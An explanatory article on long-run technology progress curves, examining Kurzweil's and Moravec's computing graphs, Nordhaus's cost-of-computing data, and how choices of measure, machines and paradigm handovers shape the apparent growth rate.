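# Long-run technology progress curves and the assumptions behind them

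## What a long-run progress curve is

A long-run progress curve is a graph that fits a single trend to several generations of technology, and sometimes to biological evolution and human history as well. The best-known examples come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. One of his graphs shows how much computing a thousand dollars bought, from the census machines of the 1890s to the personal computers of a century later. Another, "Countdown to Singularity", begins with the origin of life and ends with the World Wide Web. People use such curves to guess when a capability will arrive and to plan research or products accordingly. Some also use them to argue that history as a whole is speeding up.

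The term "long-run progress curve" covers two different kinds of graph. A performance curve plots a measurable quantity, such as speed or cost, for successive machines. A milestone graph plots the time between events that its author chose as important.

### One graph of each kind

One example of a performance curve is a graph in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century as dots. The horizontal axis shows the calendar year. The vertical axis shows price-performance, measured here as the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. This axis is logarithmic, so equal distances multiply the value by the same factor, and the distance from 1 to 1,000 is the same as the distance from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The dots rise from mechanical calculators through machines built from relays,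 vacuum tubes and transistors to computers with integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls each of these technical approaches a paradigm. The rise also gets steeper over time. Kurzweil estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

Kurzweil (2005) introduced his view of history in *The Singularity Is Near* with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which looks similar but works differently. Both axes are logarithmic and measured in years. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, from ten billion years at the left to ten years at the right. The vertical axis shows the time between that event and the next one on the list. The origin of life is at the top left, because Kurzweil puts two billion years between it and the first complex cells. The personal computer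 is at the bottom right, fourteen years before the Web. The Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal body plans), mammals, upright walking, agriculture, writing, printing and the telephone fall in between, all close to a straight line that slopes down to the right. Kurzweil also plotted the same data with an ordinary horizontal scale, where most of the events crowd against the right-hand edge. Further versions use fifteen lists of milestones by other people.

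The height of each dot on this second graph is the time between two dates, not a measurement of performance. Removing an event from the list therefore also moves the dot before it.

### Growth laws and what they look like

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth follows a formula such as y = C/(T − t), where t is time and C and T are constants, and would reach infinity at a finite date, T. All four curves in the table start at 1.

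| Time t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential: 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Double exponential: 2^(2^t − 1) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | about 2.1 billion | about 9.2 × 10^18 |
| Hyperbolic: 6/(6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |

The hyperbolic row is the slowest of the four for most of its length. At time 5 it has only just caught up with the linear row, and one step later it has no finite value at all. The double exponential row is enormous by then but still finite, and it stays finite at every later date. (It is also far more violent than anything in the computing record, where Kurzweil has the doubling time falling from three years to one over most of a century.)

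On ordinary axes, linear growth is a straight line, while exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth all curve upward and are hard to tell apart by eye. On a semi-log graph, which has a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Linear growth flattens over time on this graph. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth still curve upward, and hyperbolic growth rises without limit as time approaches T.

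A log-log graph has logarithmic scales on both axes, and a straight line on it means a power law, y = ax^k, with k as the slope. Linear growth from zero is a power law with k = 1, so it is also straight. Exponential growth curves upward, and double exponential growth curves upward more sharply. A hyperbola bends up toward its vertical asymptote at T if time is counted forward from a starting date, but it is a straight line if time is counted as the time left until T, because it is then a power law with k = −1. "Countdown to Singularity" is a log-log graph that counts time backward from the present, so its straight line does not have the same meaning as one on a semi-log graph.

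The word "singularity" comes from hyperbolic shapes like this one. Kurzweil illustrates it with y = 1/x, which grows past any limit as x approaches zero. He uses "the Singularity" for a future period in which technological change becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He says growth rates will remain finite throughout, but growth will look vertical to people with unenhanced brains.

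### The S-curve, Moore's law and Wright's law

An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a limit. The usual formula is the logistic, y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the limit, r the early growth rate and t₀ the time at which y reaches K/2. While y is a small fraction of K, the logistic is almost exactly an exponential, so the two are hard to tell apart in practice. An exponential that matches the logistic at the start is only 11 percent too high when the logistic reaches a tenth of its limit, but twice as high at the halfway point. The Alignment Forum's *Technological forecasting*, a short reference entry, states that nobody can distinguish the two curves early on and that no exponential in the real world has continued forever. Forecasters often explain the S-shape by a life cycle of birth, growth and maturity, which Ayres, in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*,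 treats as a metaphor from biology.

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who observed in the mid-1970s that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit was doubling about every two years. Strictly, the law describes only the number of components on a chip, not their speed or price. Kurzweil adds that smaller circuits also run faster because electrons have less far to travel, so by his account each doubling of transistors meant roughly four times the computing power. He expected the law to expire by 2019 but computing to keep growing. Forecasting researchers also use "Moore's law" much more loosely, for any technology whose cost or performance improves exponentially with time.

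Wright's law uses cumulative production in place of the time variable in Moore's law. It goes back to the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft in the 1930s. Under the law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the percentage is 20, a product that costs $100 will cost $80 when cumulative production has doubled and $64 when it has quadrupled. The formula is cost = ax^(−b), where x is cumulative production. This is a power law, so a log-log graph of cost against cumulative production is a straight line. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = x₀e^(gt), then cost falls exponentially over time, in proportion to e^(−bgt). The technology then follows both Wright's law and the loose version of Moore's law, and it is impossible to tell from its price history alone whether time or production caused the decline.

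### Where the graphs came from

*A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of the American historian Henry Adams's autobiography that he dated 1904, has most of the steps in making a long-run progress curve, though he drew no graph. He chose coal as his measure because, he said, nineteenth-century society had agreed to measure its progress by it. He estimated that world coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He also took an ocean steamer of 1905 with 30,000 horsepower, halved the figure for each earlier decade, and got 234 horsepower for 1835. He called that accurate enough for his purposes but did not compare it with any recorded figure.

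Adams's statistics went back only to about 1820. For the eighteenth century he assumed a doubling every twenty-five or fifty years, and he tentatively carried the same rate back to 1400. He said the exact period mattered little once the reader had accepted the acceleration. For earlier ages he claimed only that a sequence existed, and he considered a stone arrowhead as good a proof of it as a steam engine. He thought a formula of squares would serve because it was simple, but that any other would do as well. He concluded that if progress kept up its pace since 1800, Americans alive in 2000 would command unlimited power. But he also thought the human mind might grow as a plant does and reach a limit.

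Forecasting became a profession some decades later. The encyclopedia article *Forecasting, Technological* traces it to a 1935 study of thirteen major inventions for President Franklin Roosevelt's National Resource Commission, and dates its growth into an organised field to the 1960s. In *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond cites two texts from that decade, Erich Jantsch's 1967 survey for the OECD and Robert Ayres's 1969 textbook.

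The envelope curve, a forecasting technique, is the direct ancestor of Kurzweil's computing graph. To forecast how fast people will travel, a forecaster can plot the speeds of trains, propeller aircraft and jets separately. Each curve levels off as designers run out of improvements. The envelope is the line through the best speed available at each date, and it can keep rising even though each technology levels off. By 1977 the technique was routine enough for Hetman to list it among more than a dozen projection methods in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a report for NATO's aerospace research group. Hetman also wrote that such methods all assume past conditions will continue practically unchanged to the end of the forecast. He thought this a serious limitation, and hardly justifiable for social phenomena.

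Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the technique to computing on a large scale. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) plots 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 by how many millions of instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy. Some of the later data came from a computer architecture class at New York University. Each major division of the vertical axis is a thousandfold increase, and the points rise more steeply in later years. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives the doubling time as two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, eighteen months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s.

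He then estimated the computing power the line would have to reach to match the human brain. He compared the human retina with computer vision programs, credited it with about 1,000 MIPS, and multiplied by 100,000 for the size of the whole brain, which gave 100 million MIPS. In a paper of the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

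Kurzweil, an inventor, says he realised in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He says he then started to model how electronics, memory and communications were improving so that he could design for the components that would be available a few years later. He collected data through the 1990s and proposed the "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He set out the law point by point in his 2001 essay, added the milestone graphs in his 2005 book, and returned to the theme in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

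### The law of accelerating returns

In the 2001 essay Kurzweil states the law as a list, which comes to six points:

1. Evolution works by positive feedback, since the more capable methods from one stage help to create the next. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially. So-called order, meaning how well the information in the process fits a purpose, also increases.
2. The "returns" of the process, such as speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power, rise exponentially as well.
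3. As a process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it. This produces a second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.
4. Biological evolution is a process of this kind.
5. Technological evolution is another, and it continues the biological one.
6. A paradigm gives exponential growth until it has exhausted its potential. A paradigm shift then occurs and lets the growth continue.

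All six are in the same timeless present tense, so that observation, explanation and prediction run together.

Kurzweil claims in his list that both the pace of change and the returns have historically grown exponentially. He says the time between paradigm shifts halves about every ten years. The returns in computing were doubling every year when he wrote. He uses milestone graphs as evidence for the pace, and performance curves for the returns, along with graphs of DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the number of computers on the internet.

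The explanation rests on the two feedback loops in the first and third points, which Kurzweil also turns into equations and a formula that he fitted to the computing data. It has to account for the fact that growth in nature usually stops when something runs out. His example is rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they lack food and space. He answers that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources. One is its own growing order, because each generation of tools helps build the next, as when engineers use computers to design computers. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He says that an individual paradigm does follow an S-curve, and that a new paradigm takes over as the old one nears its limit.

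The prediction is mostly in the last point, because "a paradigm shift occurs" covers future shifts as well as past ones. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to follow the flat chip as the sixth paradigm of computing. He expected $1,000 to buy the processing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and that of all human brains together around 2049. With the pace of change doubling every decade, he estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He accepted that there was an eventual ceiling, because matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he thought it would not become an issue until after 2100.

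## Choosing what to measure and which machines to count

A graph of transistor counts could not begin in the 1890s, because the tabulating machines of that decade had no transistors. The relay computers of the 1930s and the vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s had none either, and zero cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. The investor Steve Jurvetson, whose *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) extends Kurzweil's graph to 128 years, wrote in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that only people in the chip business care about transistor counts.

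The transistor count also grows at a different rate from computing power. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, reported in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that computing power grew 18 percent a year faster between 1982 and 2001 than Moore's law would indicate. He took the law to mean a doubling every 18 months. Jurvetson points out that Moore never gave that figure. Moore's actual figure was two years, which would make the gap wider.

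Kurzweil insisted that his claim did not rest on Moore's law alone, so he needed a measure that applied to both a census tabulator and a personal computer. He used calculations per second per $1,000, which can be estimated for most machines that do arithmetic. But anyone who plots it has to decide what counts as one calculation, what a machine cost if nobody ever sold it, how to adjust old prices for inflation, and whether to include the operator's wages.

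### One unit for clerks and computers

Nordhaus's study is the most careful attempt to make these decisions. It covers 253 devices and rates each as a multiple of the computing power of a person who, with pencil and paper, can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus joined several end to end. For machines up to about 1944 he relied mainly on the time needed for an addition. He also used a formula of Moravec's:

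power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

Word length is the number of binary digits (bits) a machine handles at once. The numerator estimates how much information one operation delivers, and the denominator is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used an index that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation devised in 1966. It includes the time for input and output, and Knight calibrated it against the performance of real machines. For later computers, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which time a set of complete programs. One benchmark from 2000 includes chess, word processing and quantum chromodynamics.

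Nordhaus rated hand calculation from Moravec's estimates, his own tests and a 1909 booklet by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company. Burroughs, which was selling the machine, reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to add up figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. Many mechanical calculators could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. If a machine could only count upward, he assigned it a memory of one word. Estimates for the same early machine varied by as much as a factor of three. He gathered performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12, and he warned of large errors in everything before 1945. The later data are more reliable and come from US Army surveys of computers for 1945 to 1961, Knight's work, and an online compilation by John McCallum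 that runs to 2003.

An index that chains together five or six measures could accumulate large errors over a trillionfold range. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. The timings implied that the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The two figures are close, but the check covers only arithmetic and only the two ends of the chain.

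Over shorter periods, the choice of unit can matter a lot. Nordhaus compared two commercial benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. One showed performance per dollar improving by 38 percent a year and the other by 24 percent, and the publishers could not tell him why. The difference can also persist for decades. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's analysis of McCallum's data. They found that computing per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in instructions per second, but every 7.7 years when measured in floating-point operations per second (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point).

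Specialised machines are the hardest to measure in a common unit. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US government used for the 1890 census, could only count punched cards. In a government test it counted 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, much faster than any other method. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier draft of his study, rated the tabulator as a general calculator and found that a calculation on it cost 40 percent more than one by a clerk with a pencil.

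### What a calculation costs

The appendix to the 2001 draft lists the speed, purchase price and total cost of 107 devices, so we can rate the same machines in two ways. The table below covers pencil and paper, a Burroughs adding machine, and ENIAC, the electronic computer the US Army funded during the war. All amounts are in 1998 dollars. The appendix labels the price column "current dollars", but its figure for hand calculation matches the one in a summary table in 1998 dollars. A calculation here means one standard instruction, which is a larger unit than the 2007 pencil-and-paper baseline.

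| Method | Calculations per second | Purchase price | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Total cost per million calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil and paper, 1880 | 0.017 | $1.81 | 9.3 | $56,833 |
| Burroughs Model 9, 1905 | 0.067 | $4,200 | 0.016 | $16,175 |
| ENIAC, 1946 | 2,960 | $5.64 million | 0.52 | $185 |

By purchase price alone, ENIAC gave 33 times as much computing per dollar as the Burroughs. Over 41 years, that is growth of 8.9 percent a year, or a doubling every 8.1 years. By total cost, the improvement was 88-fold, or 11.5 percent a year, which is a doubling every 6.4 years.

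The difference comes from what each machine cost to run. Nordhaus converted the purchase price into an hourly charge by assuming 10 percent interest, 30 percent depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. The Burroughs then cost 84 cents an hour, and the clerk who worked it cost about $3.07. ENIAC cost $1,128 an hour, plus about $842 in operating costs. The purchase price therefore accounts for about a fifth of the cost of calculating with the Burroughs in 1905 and more than half with ENIAC in 1946, so leaving out running costs makes the older machine look better than it was. Nordhaus lowered the depreciation rate to 10 percent in the published study, which would make the improvement from the Burroughs to ENIAC about 109-fold.

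In the pencil-and-paper row, a clerk with a pencil does eighteen times as many calculations per second per dollar of equipment as ENIAC, because the equipment price leaves out the clerk's wages. A graph of calculations per second per $1,000 of equipment therefore can't sensibly include hand calculation, and it is unclear what it measures for a machine that needs a full-time operator.

Counting operators' wages creates a problem when machines no longer have a paid operator. In the appendix to Nordhaus's draft, the Altair 8800, a hobbyist's computer from 1975, cost $138 an hour to use, of which the purchase price made up only $1.21 on his assumptions. The Apple II of 1977 cost 83 cents an hour, nearly all of it purchase price. Computing per dollar of purchase price roughly doubled between the two machines. Computing per dollar of total cost rose about two-hundredfold, and most of that must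 come from the removal of the operating costs. Someone still sits at a personal computer, but Nordhaus did not charge for the user's time.

Different kinds of cost probably also explain why the draft's costs were about seven orders of magnitude away from everyone else's. AI Impacts noticed the discrepancy, and its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) repeated the warning without resolving it. One of the last machines in the appendix is a Dell that cost $1,620 and ran 2,810 million instructions per second, so the capacity to run a million instructions per second cost 58 cents. Nordhaus's figure for the Dell, $0.0000000452, is the cost of running a million instructions once. The two numbers differ by a factor of about 13 million because a computer works for millions of seconds before it loses its value.

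A machine that nobody sold has no market price, so ENIAC's figure has to be a construction cost, and such figures can be imprecise. The draft's appendix lists one machine twice, as the Harvard Mark I under 1942 at $2 million and as the ASCC Mark 1 under 1944 at $2.78 million. The total cost per calculation in the second entry is 2.7 times as high as in the first. The problem has returned with AI chips that companies rent out but do not sell. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post that extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023, therefore infers a price for Google's TPU chips from the hourly rent.

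Even when a computer has a catalogue price, someone has to decide how much of that price to count. Nordhaus gives the example of a late-2005 Dell that sold for $809 and contained a $218 processor. The rest paid for disk drives, software, assembly and so on. He estimates that excluding such extras would change the fall in the price of computing over four decades from 45 to 48 percent a year. The effect is modest, but comparing the price of a whole computer in 1965 with that of a bare chip today would overstate the fall.

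### The gain since 1850 and the break in the 1940s

Nordhaus's abstract states that computer performance has improved on manual calculation by between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the standard. His table of results gives slightly different figures for the period from 1850 to 2006:

- Raw speed rose 2.05 trillion times.
- Computing per inflation-adjusted dollar rose 7.1 trillion times.
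- Computing per hour of labour, meaning how much an hour's wage would buy, rose 73 trillion times.

The last two differ only in the deflator, the series used to make money from different years comparable. Wages rose faster than prices by about 1.5 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of ten over 156 years. Nordhaus used wages as well as prices for two reasons. Dividing by wages shows how the cost of a machine's work changed relative to a person's, and a general price index already includes some computers, so dividing by it partly divides computer prices by themselves. The choice hardly matters for a graph that spans a few decades of fast growth, but it matters a great deal for the early machines, which improved about as slowly as the rest of the economy.

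That slowness is his other main finding. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had perhaps ten times the power of a skilled clerk. In his regression, the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by 0.6 percent a year before 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It then halved about every 18 months from 1945 to 1955, roughly every three years between 1975 and 1985, and every eleven months in the following decade. A statistical test placed the break in trend at 1944, though that year could not be distinguished from neighbouring years with the available data.

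Kurzweil estimated a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, which would mean a ten-thousandfold gain. An average over that period combines three decades of mechanical calculators, in which Nordhaus found little progress, with the first few years of electronic machines. The smooth early slope on Kurzweil's graph is therefore weaker evidence of a steady process than the post-war record. Nordhaus's pre-war data are poor, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to hide growth at Kurzweil's rate.

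His figures also differ sharply from official ones. US government indexes showed the inflation-adjusted price of computers falling by about 18 to 31 percent a year, depending on the index and period, while his price of computing power fell by 51 to 58 percent a year. He gives two explanations. The official statisticians used the prices of components and features and did not measure how fast a computer completed a task. Computers had also come to do much more than compute, and the extra parts this required got cheaper more slowly than processors did.

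He also did not think the gain in computing translated directly into a gain in welfare. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so even very fast improvement could do little for the economy in 1945.

### Which machines to count

The envelope method needs only the best machine available at each date, while measuring the trend in what people actually used would require a sample weighted by sales. Nordhaus instead included every device for which he could find a minimum of price and performance data. This is reasonable when records are scarce, but it makes the sample depend on which data happened to survive. By his estimate, manufacturers made about 780,000 calculating machines between 1911 and 1920, but the draft's appendix lists only two machines for that decade. It has ten entries for 1938 to 1943, most of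 them single machines from laboratories, governments or lone inventors.

The sixteen entries in the source list for Kurzweil's graph, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include web chronologies, online museums, a retrospective by *PC Magazine*, an article in *BYTE* about the making of a chip, two works of computing history, issues of a journal on the history of computing, and two sets of data from Moravec. One web page required a password. The list does not match sources to machines or give a rule for choosing the machines. Chronologies and museums also favour machines that were first, fast or famous. That is acceptable for a graph of the frontier, but such a graph should exclude the ordinary machines that this one includes.

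Early prototypes distort a fitted line the most, because they could be very expensive for the work they did. The worst machine in Nordhaus's draft is Konrad Zuse's first computer, from 1938, at $479,000 per million calculations. A clerk with a pencil was eight times cheaper, and Zuse's next machine, a year later, was almost ten times cheaper. Colossus, a British code-breaking machine from 1943, had the lowest cost of the period, at $311. The cost of a calculation therefore varied about 1,500-fold among machines built within six years. By contrast, the costs for the three computers from 2001 are within 28 percent of one another.

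Because the early data points are so scattered, a chart-maker can get very different growth rates from sound data. A line from the Millionaire, a desk calculator of 1895, to EDSAC, a computer that Cambridge University completed in 1949, shows speed per dollar of purchase price doubling every 8.1 years. If the line starts instead from the Adding Tabulator, a punched-card machine of 1907 priced at $174,000, the doubling time is 3.9 years. Kurzweil's graph starts with census machines, which were large and expensive for the arithmetic they did. That lowers the left end of the line and makes the rise steeper.

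Skilled users raise the same question as exceptional machines. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. Nordhaus worked out that the champion had about four and a half times the power of hand calculation. But Japanese licensing exams suggested that someone at the lowest grade was only about 10 percent faster than a person with a pencil, and Nordhaus plotted the abacus at that novice level. Had he used the champion, the abacus would have come close to the Burroughs adding machine, and the curve for the mechanical age would have looked even flatter.

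The fastest machine is usually not the one with the lowest price for a given speed. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002, and it cost about 34 times as much for a given speed as a Dell personal computer did in 2004. A curve through the fastest machines and a curve through the best-value machines can therefore both be described as the frontier.

Counting only the cheapest machines is also risky, because an implausibly low price is likely to be an error. AI Impacts examined a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware that could do a billion floating-point operations per second. Prices in the table fell tenfold about every four years, compared with every 7.7 years in Sandberg and Bostrom's larger dataset. But the table had only two entries from before 1990, and its 2015 entry was more than ten times cheaper than any price AI Impacts could find elsewhere. The researchers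 tried for half an hour to confirm that entry and could not.

Gaps in the surviving record can make measured growth too slow or too fast. If poor early machines are missing, the average early machine looks better than it was, and measured growth is too slow. A frontier line, which tracks only the best machines, is unaffected by missing poor ones, but if one of the best early machines is missing, the line starts too low and rises too steeply.

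Several of the graphs share data, so their agreement does not settle the matter. Nordhaus's draft drew heavily on Moravec and Kurzweil, and Kurzweil's figures appeared to come largely from Moravec. When Nordhaus asked where the numbers for the earliest machines came from, he got no useful reply. He traced at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 earliest systems. AI Impacts found that two of the four long-run datasets it compared went back to Moravec, suspected that the other two had some sources in common, and recommended that somebody check Moravec's data.

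### Calculations with smaller numbers

AI chips have reopened the question of what counts as one calculation. A 32-bit number in the usual floating-point format has about seven significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number about one. Four bits can represent at most 16 values and eight bits at most 256, so an 8-bit format cannot represent most of the five-digit numbers Nordhaus's clerk added. Operations on shorter numbers need less circuitry and move less data, so a chip can do more of them per second, and neural networks tolerate the rounding.

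As a result, one chip can have several speeds. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, does twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* reports twice the price-performance for the same chip at the same price. If a graph uses 16-bit figures for an older chip and 8-bit figures for its successor, one doubling comes from the change of format. Moravec's formula would correct for very little of this, because for a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory it scores an 8-bit operation only about 8 percent below a 16-bit one. A chip that did twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones would still get 1.85 times the rating.

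One remedy is to hold the number format fixed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots 32-bit operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. It includes a GPU if developers used it to train a model with more than a billion parameters, or if its maker designed it for machine learning. The fixed format makes the chart understate what AI developers gained because, according to the page, they now mostly train at lower precision. For a climate modeller who needs all seven digits of 32-bit precision, the chart is a more accurate measure than the chip's fastest advertised speed.

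The chart also shows theoretical peak speed, which real programs seldom reach. AI Impacts thought the ratio of peak to actual performance was probably roughly constant over time, which would leave the growth rate unaffected, but this was an impression, not a measurement.

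## Joining successive technologies into one curve

Kurzweil defends his computing graph by arguing that a new paradigm takes over whenever the S-curve of the old one levels off. The whole sequence can then be exponential, but only if each new technology arrives on time and improves enough on the last.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

To draw an envelope curve, a forecaster plots the S-curve of each generation, draws a smooth line that touches all of them and extends it, as MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* explains in a short guide. The line is exponential only under certain conditions. Suppose that every technology follows a logistic curve with the same early growth rate, that each limit is m times the previous one, and that each technology reaches its halfway point T years after its predecessor. Every S-curve is then a copy of the one before it, T years later and m times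 as high. If E(t) is the performance of the best technology available in year t, then

E(t + T) = m × E(t)

Performance therefore multiplies by m every T years. This is exponential growth at a rate of m^(1/T) − 1 a year, with a fluctuation around the trend that repeats every T years. If the limit rises a hundredfold every 20 years, the rate is 100^(1/20) − 1, or about 26 percent a year, so performance doubles about every three years.

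The best available performance can fall far below the smooth line. If each technology improves by 65 percent a year while it is young, the best available performance climbs steeply for about fourteen years of each twenty-year cycle. It then hardly moves for about six years, because the old technology is close to its limit and the new one is still worse. The smooth line touches each S-curve at a little over half its limit. When the new technology overtakes the old one, the line is about six times higher than the best machine available. A sixfold gap is easy to miss on a graph like Jurvetson's, where each step on the vertical axis is a hundredfold increase.

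Successive technologies can arrive at irregular intervals and still follow one straight line on a logarithmic scale, but only if the logarithm of each improvement divided by the wait for it stays the same. For example, a hundredfold improvement after twenty years and a thousandfold improvement after thirty have the same slope. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a study of computing, storage and communications data, calls the idea that successive technologies keep to one rate the "invariant slope" hypothesis.

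The table below shows what happens when one successor performs worse than expected. It starts with a technology whose limit is 1 and gives the highest limit any technology has reached by each date.

| | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 | Year 80 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every successor on time and a hundredfold better | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 25.9% |
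| Third technology 20 years late | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 18.9% |
| Third technology only tenfold better | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 22.3% |

In both of the lower rows, growth eventually returns to 26 percent a year, but the curve never gets back to the old line. The late successor leaves it twenty years behind for good. The weak one leaves it ten times too low, which is about ten years behind. (The middle row assumes that later technologies have to wait for the third. If the fourth can arrive in year 60 regardless, the curve recovers completely.)

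A long graph can easily hide such a failure. On a semi-log graph, a straight line fitted to the five points in the middle row accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the logarithms, even though nothing improved for twenty years. A good straight-line fit over a century is therefore weak evidence that every successor arrived on time.

### From the census machine to the AI chip

Kurzweil's examples of his five paradigms are the calculating equipment of the 1890 census, a relay-based code-breaking machine from the Second World War, the vacuum-tube computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor computers used in the first space launches, and the personal computer on which he dictated his essay. He calls the wartime machine Turing's "Robinson" and says it broke the Enigma code, but this confuses two machines. Turing's Bombe attacked Enigma, while the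 Robinson attacked a different German cipher and used vacuum tubes as well as relays. Neither was a general-purpose computer, so rating either in calculations per second raises the same problem as rating Hollerith's tabulator.

Jurvetson's version of the graph continues the line through two more changes of technology. The first is from the CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, to the GPU. The second is from the GPU to the ASIC, a chip designed for one kind of task, in this case running neural networks.

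| Handover | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical calculators to relays | Moving parts | Electric switches can work through a series of steps without an operator |
| Relays to vacuum tubes | Logic built from on-off switches | Nothing has to move, so switching is roughly a thousand times faster |
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | Electronic switching and stored programs | The switches are solid, smaller and cooler |
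| Transistors to integrated circuits | The transistor | Factories make many transistors and their wiring together on one piece of silicon |
| CPUs to GPUs | The silicon chip | Many simple processors do the same kind of calculation in parallel |
| GPUs to AI chips | Parallel arithmetic on silicon | The circuits suit neural networks and little else, often with shorter numbers |

The early handovers replaced the physical switch but left the computer useful for much the same work, while the last two kept the transistor and narrowed the range of work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that if a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, no number of parallel processors can make it more than ten times faster. Heat stopped engineers from raising the clock speed of ordinary processors much after about 2002. Progress then slowed sharply for programs that do not suit a GPU,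 while the curve on Jurvetson's graph kept rising because it had moved to other chips and other customers. Jurvetson says that thousands of machines lie unplotted below the line, including everything Intel made in the past fifteen years.

The technologies also did not replace one another at regular intervals. Mechanical calculators were the only technology on the early part of the graph, for about fifty years. Relays, tubes, transistors and integrated circuits then all entered between about 1940 and 1965, and nothing has replaced the integrated circuit since. Jurvetson's graph shows a 10²¹-fold improvement over 128 years, which averages 46 percent a year. He puts the doubling time at one year for roughly the last 35 years, which gives a 34-billion-fold improvement. About half the height of the graph therefore comes from improvements in the integrated circuit, without a change of paradigm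 in Kurzweil's sense.

The older technologies did overlap, as an envelope curve requires. In Kurzweil's account, transistors took over when engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, but he dates the transistor to about 1947, five years before the tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's win. Because engineers already had the replacement while tube computers were still improving, the line has no long flat stretch in the 1950s.

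His forecast of a sixth paradigm, three-dimensional circuits, has been less accurate. His main example was circuits built from carbon nanotubes, and he also listed optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, so he was partly right about the third dimension, but nanotube computers are still laboratory devices. The curve continued without them, through GPUs and AI chips.

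Jurvetson also considers the trend independent of the economy and advises businesses to plan on another twenty years of it. The last dot on his graph is a forecast of what an analog chip from the company Mythic would achieve in 2026 if Mythic moved it to a finer manufacturing process. Jurvetson has said that he invested in this kind of chip.

### The curve that seemed to predict the Moon landing

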